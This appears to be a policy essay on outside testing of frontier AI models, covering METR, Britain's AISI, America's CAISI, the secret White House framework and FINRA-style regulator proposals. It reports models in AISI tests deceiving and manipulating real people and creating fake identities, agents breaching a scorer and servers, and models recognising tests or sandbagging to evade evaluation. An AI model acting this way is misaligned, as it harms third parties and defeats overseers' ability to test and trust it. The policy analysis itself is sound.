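The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September are a separate arrangement with better terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees employee-level access to its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though it can ask for redactions in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. That comparison is generous, because banks cannot choose or dismiss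 their inspectors.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has created a middle tier for evaluators who, like METR, can publish without its approval but receive less information. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

For two weeks in October, METR worked at Anthropic under both sets of terms. Anthropic had a broad right to redact METR's study of research speed and a narrow right to redact the work of METR's embedded staff. The next report on research speed will be a good test of the new terms. Their reported grounds for redaction do not include information "that could accelerate other AI developers", although some of it could presumably be redacted as details of how the models are built. If Anthropic again removes most of the key evidence, it will have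 to stretch the permitted grounds, and METR will be free to object.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators like these, including who should fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. A lab can offer all of this voluntarily, as Anthropic has, but only a government can guarantee that the lab will keep offering it after a report it dislikes.

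## Government testing of models before release

In Britain and the United States, government staff already test some frontier models before the public can use them. This goes further than Clegg did in Amsterdam, where he said baseline standards need not mean testing before release. Taxpayers pay the testers, so a lab cannot reward them for leniency or cut their income for being strict. But labs hand over their models voluntarily in both countries, and neither government's testers can legally delay a release.

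### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Its American equivalent gets $10 million. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

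AISI has no legal powers, so it cannot compel a lab to submit a model or delay the release of one it has tested. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. If AISI thought a model was dangerous and the lab disagreed, the lab could still release it.

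The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well their safeguards hold up. In 2025 a model completed one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which can require ten years of experience, for the first time, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. AISI also reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Such trends are hard to get from system cards because each lab designs the tests for its own models, while AISI can give the same tasks to models from rival labs.

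In tests in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

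AISI said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the sample is effectively much smaller than 19, and its researchers do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. The result therefore does not show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous. AISI deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed it. But it had made roughly OpenAI's mistake and began building real-time monitoring only afterwards, which suggests that a government examiner is not automatically more careful than a lab.

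### How secure is AISI's access?

Ministers decide model by model whether to disclose that AISI has tested a model, so the public often cannot tell which ones it has seen. When an MP asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models, AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in June the government told the House of Lords that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

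In September, Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". By October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident that this would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

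The MPs want Parliament to create a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each company uses its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its models meet it, which is almost exactly Clegg's complaint.

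Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argues in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that if Britain forced labs to submit their models for testing, it might lose access to them, and that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having no regulation. This worry is serious because Britain has no major AI developer. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that found labs had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union.

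Those figures can also support the opposite conclusion. The EU regulates AI much more heavily than Britain does, yet about nine in ten releases still arrived there on time. This is not conclusive, because a compulsory test before release might deter companies more than existing rules do. But Britain can lose access without passing any law, as happened in September, when the decision was partly the US government's.

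On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest aim of learning how AI-related security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. Even on Smith's reading, a developer could come under the bill because an energy company or data centre uses its model. The proposed power would be narrower than a general right to examine every frontier model before release, which Reynolds was still arguing against in December.

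### The American centre and the executive order

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it but kept its main job, testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

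By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that labs often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, that CAISI can test in classified settings, and that the agreements also allow tests after release. This gives CAISI good access, but the agreements are voluntary, and no statute guarantees that CAISI will continue to exist.

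CAISI is independent of the labs but not of politicians. Its previous director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job and was removed after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. There are decent reasons to keep a lab's former employees from examining it, but a government that removes an examiner during a dispute with a company may also want the tests to produce a particular result.

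On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role to other agencies. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to do two things within 60 days:

- **Write a classified test** of how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify.
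- **Design a voluntary framework** under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly creates no power to license models or clear them for release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a lab could comply by offering only two days. The order covers only cyber abilities, which leaves biological weapons to CAISI's separate agreements, and it does not name CAISI. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it does require consultation with the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, but this requirement was added late.

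BGR, a lobbying firm, also reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. METR spent 77 days studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Testing one model's hacking ability is a smaller job, and government teams have more staff than METR. Still, 30 days is short for a team that must learn to get the best out of an unfamiliar model before it can say what the model cannot do.

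### The framework nobody can read

Officials finished the framework by 1 August, on schedule, according to Semafor. Three days later they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They were still keeping it secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The accord that the White House reached with labs later that month relies instead on auditors whom the labs hire.

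The known details of the framework come from leaks. It reportedly applies to closed models (those that users can reach only through the developer's own service) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

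During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the lab's own employees would have limited access to it. The limit on access could matter more than the test itself. Labs use their newest models internally for months, as Anthropic does to speed up its research, and outsiders usually see nothing of that use. A rule that took the model away from its makers for up to 30 days would be a substantial restriction, and it would give a lab a strong reason not to volunteer, or to volunteer for as few days as possible.

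Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) likewise describes a review of closed models only. This spares the developers of open models some trouble, but several of them are unhappy about it. They fear that customers will prefer a closed model with the government's apparent approval, and they do not know whether they could submit their own models. They also object that a handful of dominant companies attended the meeting where officials explained the rules. Small labs that were not there have to decide whether to opt in without having read the rules.

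The secrecy is partly justified. If the NSA published its test questions, labs could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn which kinds of hacking AI does well. But neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model or to the number of days a review usually takes. Publishing those would address much of the smaller labs' complaint and do almost no harm. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

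There is also some doubt about how voluntary the rules are. In June the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. The same month, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman agreed, but told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need the government's approval for their lists of early-access partners, though the White House calls participation voluntary.

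A lab that has watched a competitor lose two products will probably not refuse a 30-day review, so the government can in effect delay a release, whatever the order says about licensing. This pressure is worse than a law in some respects, because a law would set out what a model must do to pass, and a company that disagreed could go to court. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". People who want much stricter oversight of AI should share his concern, because an informal arrangement can also let a favoured company's model pass too easily.

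Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. No outsider checks the work, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to the most powerful models.

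Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI labs for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it is weaker as a check on the government, because the defence establishment whose judgement the centres would review also funds them. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which seems an easy improvement.

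### When a model can recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness can tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave better in the test than it will afterwards. Independence from the lab cannot solve this problem, so even a government with a legal right to test every model, a public standard and plenty of time would face it.

Tests are often recognisable as tests. An examiner who wants to know whether a model will steal a password might invent a company, give the model a dull task and leave the password somewhere convenient. Real offices are messier and rarely present such an obvious opportunity. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can notice the difference, even if its developer did not intend it to. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations.

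A made-up example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one real task out of 100, and never does it when it recognises a test. The table shows the chance that examiners see the behaviour at least once:

| Share of tests the model recognises | One examiner runs 500 tests | A second examiner runs 500 more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | Over 99.9% |
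| 90% | 39% | 63% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, it misbehaves in only one test in 1,000, so the chance that 500 tests catch it is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. Adding a second examiner helps a little, but only because it adds more tests. It makes no difference whether that examiner is a government agency, a charity or the lab itself, because the model reacts to the content of the test, not to who runs it. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because a chimney's emissions do not depend on who measures them, whereas the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

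The agents in the OpenAI breach mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked, which showed that models can respond to being graded. But they were in an obvious hacking test, so the breach does not measure how often a model can spot a disguised one. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that AISI's research suggests models' cheating could become harder to detect as they become more capable.

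Both models deceived real people during AISI's July tests, so models do not always behave well when they are being tested. Much of AISI's and CAISI's work tests what a model is able to do, and evaluation awareness is a much smaller problem there than in tests of how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it has that ability. A model could hide an ability by failing on purpose, but faking a success is harder.

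The best way to keep models from recognising tests may be to build the tests from real tasks, with all their clutter. But outside examiners usually lack the lab's records of how people use its models. Without good access to these records, an independent examiner's tests could be easier for a model to recognise than the lab's own.

### Before release or after

A good argument for continuing to examine models after release is that in ordinary use there is no test for them to recognise. Examiners also have more time, and can learn from the mistakes and attacks of millions of users instead of trying to imagine them. If something goes wrong with a closed model, the lab can withdraw it, because it runs on computers the lab controls. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were withdrawn after problems emerged, although AISI had tested both before release.

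The opposing argument is that some harm cannot be undone. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha on 5 December that "released models cannot be recalled". She wants developers to allow tests before release, as in aviation and medicine, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). Withdrawing a closed model prevents further misuse but does not recover data already stolen with it. Learning from experience is too dangerous if one of the first users might build a biological weapon.

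The comparison with medicine supports testing models before release, but it also supports giving the tester power to block them. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval and that keeps collecting reports of side effects afterward. Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a model's release. Their tests mostly inform the lab, which is valuable when the lab wants to know the results but much less so when it has already chosen a launch date.

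Testing before release is the last chance to stop the public from causing harm with a model, but it comes too late for some dangers, such as the Hugging Face breach. A lab, or a model that escapes from it, can cause harm months earlier. The MPs therefore want safeguards to apply while labs are developing a model, which would require something closer to the evaluators now working inside Anthropic than to a 30-day inspection at the end.

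Metreweli's argument is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, even if it finds a serious flaw the next day, and users can remove the safeguards. Yet the American framework apparently covers closed models, which a company could switch off within hours, and leaves out open ones. The US government has no obvious way to make Alibaba or DeepSeek submit their models, which may be the ones that worry it most. It could at least invite American developers of open-weight models to submit theirs, and some have been asking whether they can.

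## The proposed industry standards body modelled on FINRA

Neither the British nor the American government's testers can legally stop a lab from releasing a model that worries them. The proposal that Hadas Gold asked Clegg about in Amsterdam would eventually give that power to a new organisation, which the labs would fund and the US government would supervise. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026, and within days the White House was considering its own version. Both took FINRA as their model.

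### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerages and 630,000 registered representatives, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*. A firm generally has to join before it can sell securities to the American public. Members' fees fund FINRA. Some of its board comes from the industry, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that public governors must outnumber industry governors.

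When FINRA wants to change a rule, it sends the draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comments and can reject it. FINRA's examiners inspect brokerages' records for signs that the firms are cheating customers or selling them unsuitable investments. If a firm has broken the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. Expulsion normally ends a firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

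FINRA's critics can point to its record with the "restricted" label, which warns investors about high-risk brokerages. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public information on customer complaints, regulatory cases and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for securities litigation firms, so it may be inclined to find fault, and a new power can take time to use. Still, FINRA's failure to label any firm is hard to defend when the label was meant to identify the worst of more than 3,000.

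FINRA also does a different job from the one Hassabis has in mind. It mainly polices how brokers behave and, as Mint points out, has little to do with vetting financial products before they go on sale. Testing AI models before release would be closer to approving drugs. FINRA is therefore a precedent for who pays and who supervises, but it has little experience in deciding whether a product is safe.

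### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is driving AI forward faster than anyone can understand it. He wants the United States to set up a standards body that would work roughly like this:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a score above which a model counts as frontier. Models below the line, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
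2. The developer of a frontier model gives the body access for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. If serious vulnerabilities turn up after release, the developer works with the body to fix them.

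Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This requirement would cover foreign and American models, both open and closed, which makes it broader than the White House's existing voluntary review. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

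Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with the labs for staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not say how many seats the labs would have, which matters because the plan relies on their money.

The labs would also help to write the first tests. Later, the body would develop its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This is a sensible way to build up expertise, but it means that the labs would be helping to write the tests they take during the voluntary period, which is supposed to show whether the tests are good enough to become compulsory.

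It is also unclear who would decide whether the trial had succeeded. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers. But he told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, and he wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the standards. Without a date or test for making it compulsory, the system could stay voluntary indefinitely.

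The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who all run AI labs, wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them. This was more than Clegg asked for two months later.

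They probably had reasons besides safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government's interventions over their models in June were excessive. A standing body with published rules would be easier to plan around than officials who might intervene at any time. But a company that wants predictable rules for selfish reasons can still be right that they are better than improvised ones.

### The White House's draft order

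Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC. Officials had not decided how to fund it, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

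The plan would have let Wall Street help set the standards alongside the AI companies. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so they would have good reason to want stricter tests for it than the labs might choose, but they have no comparable stake in tests for biological weapons.

The SEC is an odd supervisor for either kind of test. Kahn says it was chosen because it can legally delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which few agencies can do. But Congress gave it that authority to regulate securities, so an executive order probably could not oblige AI labs to join a new body. Congress would have to pass a law, as it did in 2005 for the electricity grid. There, a separate, industry-backed organisation writes reliability standards and a federal energy regulator approves them.

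By mid-August officials had presented the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the makers of state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) noted reports that the order had stalled.

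Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump the week before, and Politico's account of the call, which Mint summarises, prompted the question to Clegg. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that he opposed a national AI regulator, but there is little evidence that he stopped the order. Trump placed the call, one person briefed on it said that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change course, and officials said in early September that they were still considering the plan.

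According to the same person, Zuckerberg did ask that anyone appointed to the regulator share Trump's preference for light regulation. That request may matter more than his opposition, because a regulator whose leaders do not believe in regulating may do very little even with a large budget and strong legal powers.

By then the White House was choosing between a body like FINRA and voluntary ratings like those for films. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, observes that the argument had moved from whether to have self-regulation to how much. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House instead. A few days later Bessent, who had helped to design the regulator, called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. A new White House task force has 120 days, until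 about February 2027, to report on what the federal government's responsibilities for AI should be.

As of early December, there is no public sign that the draft order is moving again. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, but he remains chair of Google DeepMind and says he will devote more time to policy. On 4 December he went to Buckingham Palace to support a set of AI principles that King Charles had convened the industry to write, but these are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The day before, Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, proposed an international standards body for AI, modelled on the boards that govern global finance, as a realistic alternative to a treaty that China and the United States are unlikely to sign. The American government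 seems to have lost interest in copying financial regulation, though the idea still has distinguished supporters.

### Would the labs still be marking their own homework?

If the labs paid for a common examiner, no lab would mark its own model. They might still mark their homework collectively, and whether they did would depend on which decisions they controlled. Competing labs want different things when the examiner is judging one company's model, but often want the same thing when it is writing the rules:

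| Decision | What the lab under examination wants | What its rivals probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model pass? | Yes | No, or not yet |
| How high is the pass mark? | Low | Low |
| How long can a review take? | Not long | Not long |
| Must labs submit models they use only internally? | No | No |

Rivalry therefore gives some protection against favouritism towards one lab, but much less against a standard that is too easy for all labs. The table is a simplification, because a lab that has spent heavily on safety might want a pass mark that its rivals would struggle to reach, and Anthropic has asked for rules that its competitors do not want. But even a lab with the safest models would prefer tests that its own models pass.

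Pooling the money should help, since a central pool was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. But the regulator there set the pollution limits, and the factories had no seat on a board that could loosen those limits.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 members, so the average member pays about 0.03% of total member contributions. If five frontier labs split the cost of an AI body equally, each would pay 20%. The real contrast is smaller, because big brokerages pay far more than small ones, but losing one lab would still hurt the AI body much more than losing one brokerage hurts FINRA. Brokerages also cannot easily leave FINRA, while a lab that disliked a result could leave the AI body as long as membership was voluntary, taking a fifth of the budget with it. Hassabis's body would therefore be least independent in its first years, when it had to prove that its tests worked.

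Nguyen and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and co-author Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They think a body inspired by FINRA could work if its designers settle some hard questions at the start. They would split the work in three and fund each part differently. People funded only from outside the industry would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering group such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of serving the public would then do the testing, perhaps by pairing the defence research organisation RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

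This split keeps the labs' money out of setting the pass mark, the issue on which their interests are most alike. It is less clear who would pay for the testing. Nguyen and colleagues want labs to commit funding for several years at a time and to tie it to guaranteed access, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either after a harsh report. The access would extend to unreleased models that the lab uses internally. Including these models is the biggest improvement on Hassabis's plan, because a review just before release would have missed the Hugging Face breach.

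Secrecy is a harder problem. A body with early access to every lab's models would hold many national security secrets, which FINRA's inspections do not turn up, and would be an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled the results, the body could become one of their branches. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving each lab its detailed findings in confidence and classifying only the details of dangerous abilities. They would fix these tiers from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more unless limits are defined.

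They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, since benchmarks and certificates go out of date quickly. They would instead certify a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring, and say openly that early results are provisional. This is honest about the science, but as EY's audit of Facebook illustrated, a company can follow a sound process and still have a harmful product. A body that certified only processes would need another way to learn what the models can do.

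To give the body legitimacy, Nguyen and colleagues' last recommendation is to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and to protect funding for work on people's rights. Britain, South Korea and other allies may not accept verdicts from a body that American companies fund, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. These changes would slow the body down and cause more disagreement within it. But if Clegg is right that public anger will force a change, a technical committee of labs and security agencies is unlikely to calm that anger.

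### Zuckerberg's case against it

Zuckerberg thinks labs already have enough reason to be careful. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote on X that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that set AI products apart. He predicted, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and added that labs would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm. His example was Meta's decision earlier in the year to delay its Muse agent to make it more secure, which it did without waiting for its rivals, according to Thomas.

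Competition rewards some kinds of safety. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and may buy a different one. But customers cannot easily see whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and most of the pathogen's victims would not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers. Competition also rewards speed, which is what executives were responding to when they reportedly told worried OpenAI employees that testing had to go ahead on schedule.

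Liability covers some of the gap, because it lets people outside the sale recover their losses. The sums can be large, as in Meta's settlement with the states, but the process is slow. That settlement came almost five years after Frances Haugen's leak. A lawsuit also needs evidence, which was hard to get from Meta and would probably be hard to get from an AI lab without outside examiners. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. If the worst outcome would bankrupt a lab many times over, the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough, because it would bear only a small part of the cost.

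Zuckerberg's second argument is about China. In an August essay, he wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* quotes him as preferring close collaboration with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline". His concern is reasonable because the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and a month's delay would erase a lead of a few weeks.

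The lost time is smaller than it may sound, though, because the delays do not add up. Suppose an American lab is three months ahead of its Chinese competitors and releases a new model every four months. If every release comes out a month late, the public lead falls to two months and stays there, since the lab can train its next model while examiners look at the current one. The lead would shrink by less than a month if the review overlapped with the lab's own final tests. It would shrink by more if the lab had to stop using the model during the review, because the model could not then help build the next one.

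The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If a month's delay is so costly that the government should not impose it, a lab that finds a worrying result shortly before a launch has a strong commercial reason not to spend a month investigating it. Meta's decision to delay Muse is evidence that a company can resist that pressure, but it does not show that every lab will, or that Meta will when a rival is about to overtake it.

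Finally, Zuckerberg says that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too". In August he promised to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. These measures are better than nothing, but Meta still picks the evaluators, much as it picked EY. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the company's votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

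His most interesting objection is that a single regulator would itself concentrate power. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. Clegg might sympathise, since he complains that AI concentrates power in very few hands. A body that could block any model in the country would be powerful, and a president could abuse it by appointing loyalists. But leaving the decision with the labs also leaves it with a handful of people, and nobody outside the companies can vote them out or appeal against their decisions.

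### Sacks and the film ratings

Trump still listens to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. In May, Sacks warned him that even voluntary testing could become a licence that companies needed in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory, according to Fortune (2026). Trump postponed signing the order. When Hassabis published his essay in July, Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

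By August he had turned against it. According to Shortform's summary of his 21 August podcast, he argued that a body like FINRA would be self-regulatory in name only and would act as a government agency whose approval every model would need. He compared a government regulator to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn (2026) replied that month that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

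Sacks's queue is a practical worry, but it is mostly a question of staffing. If five labs each submitted a frontier model every two months, the body would receive 30 a year. If each review took 30 days, about two and a half would be under way at once, on average. Launches tend to bunch together, however, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models within a month of one another in the summer. Five capable teams could probably cope with that, but two would soon have a backlog. Opponents of regulation say that the government could never afford the necessary talent, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*, but that is an argument for letting the industry pay.

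Sacks would prefer a system like the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body for the big American studios. Labels would be voluntary for developers, and no official would have to approve a release. Sacks credits the film industry's standards with preventing more intrusive government intervention, and he said that Musk supported the idea.

A film rating works well because it informs the people at risk. A parent who sees that a film is violent can choose another one, and a violent film doesn't harm a child who never watches it. But AI's worst risks fall on people who have not chosen to use a model. If a model were labelled as unusually good at helping with cyberattacks, a cautious bank might avoid it, but the bank's attackers would know which model to get.

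Voluntary ratings can also be hard to do without. American studios can release a film without a rating, but many cinemas will not show it. AI ratings could have similar power if cloud companies, insurers and government departments refused to deal with unrated models. That would make the scheme much more useful for safety, but it would also turn the labels into the informal licences that Sacks warned Trump about in May.

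### Letting rivals do the testing

In a July interview, Musk proposed that the leading labs examine one another. They would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and each would give its competitors a week or two with a new model before release. The government would intervene only if a lab ignored a problem that others had found. "Competitors can keep each other honest", he said, and he doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

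OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused much less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude overall.

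So both companies published unflattering results about their own models, which counts against the fear that rivals would use the tests only to attack each other. They also understood the technology well enough to design probing tests, as Musk says competitors would. But the stakes were low because the models were already on sale. A bad result could not delay a launch, and neither company had to reveal an unreleased product. Six large companies, not including Musk's xAI, share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but even they do not share unreleased models through it.

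With a launch at stake, the incentives would be worse in two opposite ways. A lab about to release a competing product could exaggerate a flaw to gain a few weeks. But the labs would also review each other repeatedly. If Google held up an OpenAI model in March, OpenAI could hold up a Google model in May, so both might decide not to look too hard. An outsider reading a run of favourable reports could not tell whether the models were safe or the companies were going easy on each other.

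Rivals could still help an independent examiner by submitting tests or reporting flaws they had found in a released model. The examiner, having no competing product, would decide what the results meant. It would gain much of the rivals' expertise without having to rely on their motives.

### Keeping out small companies

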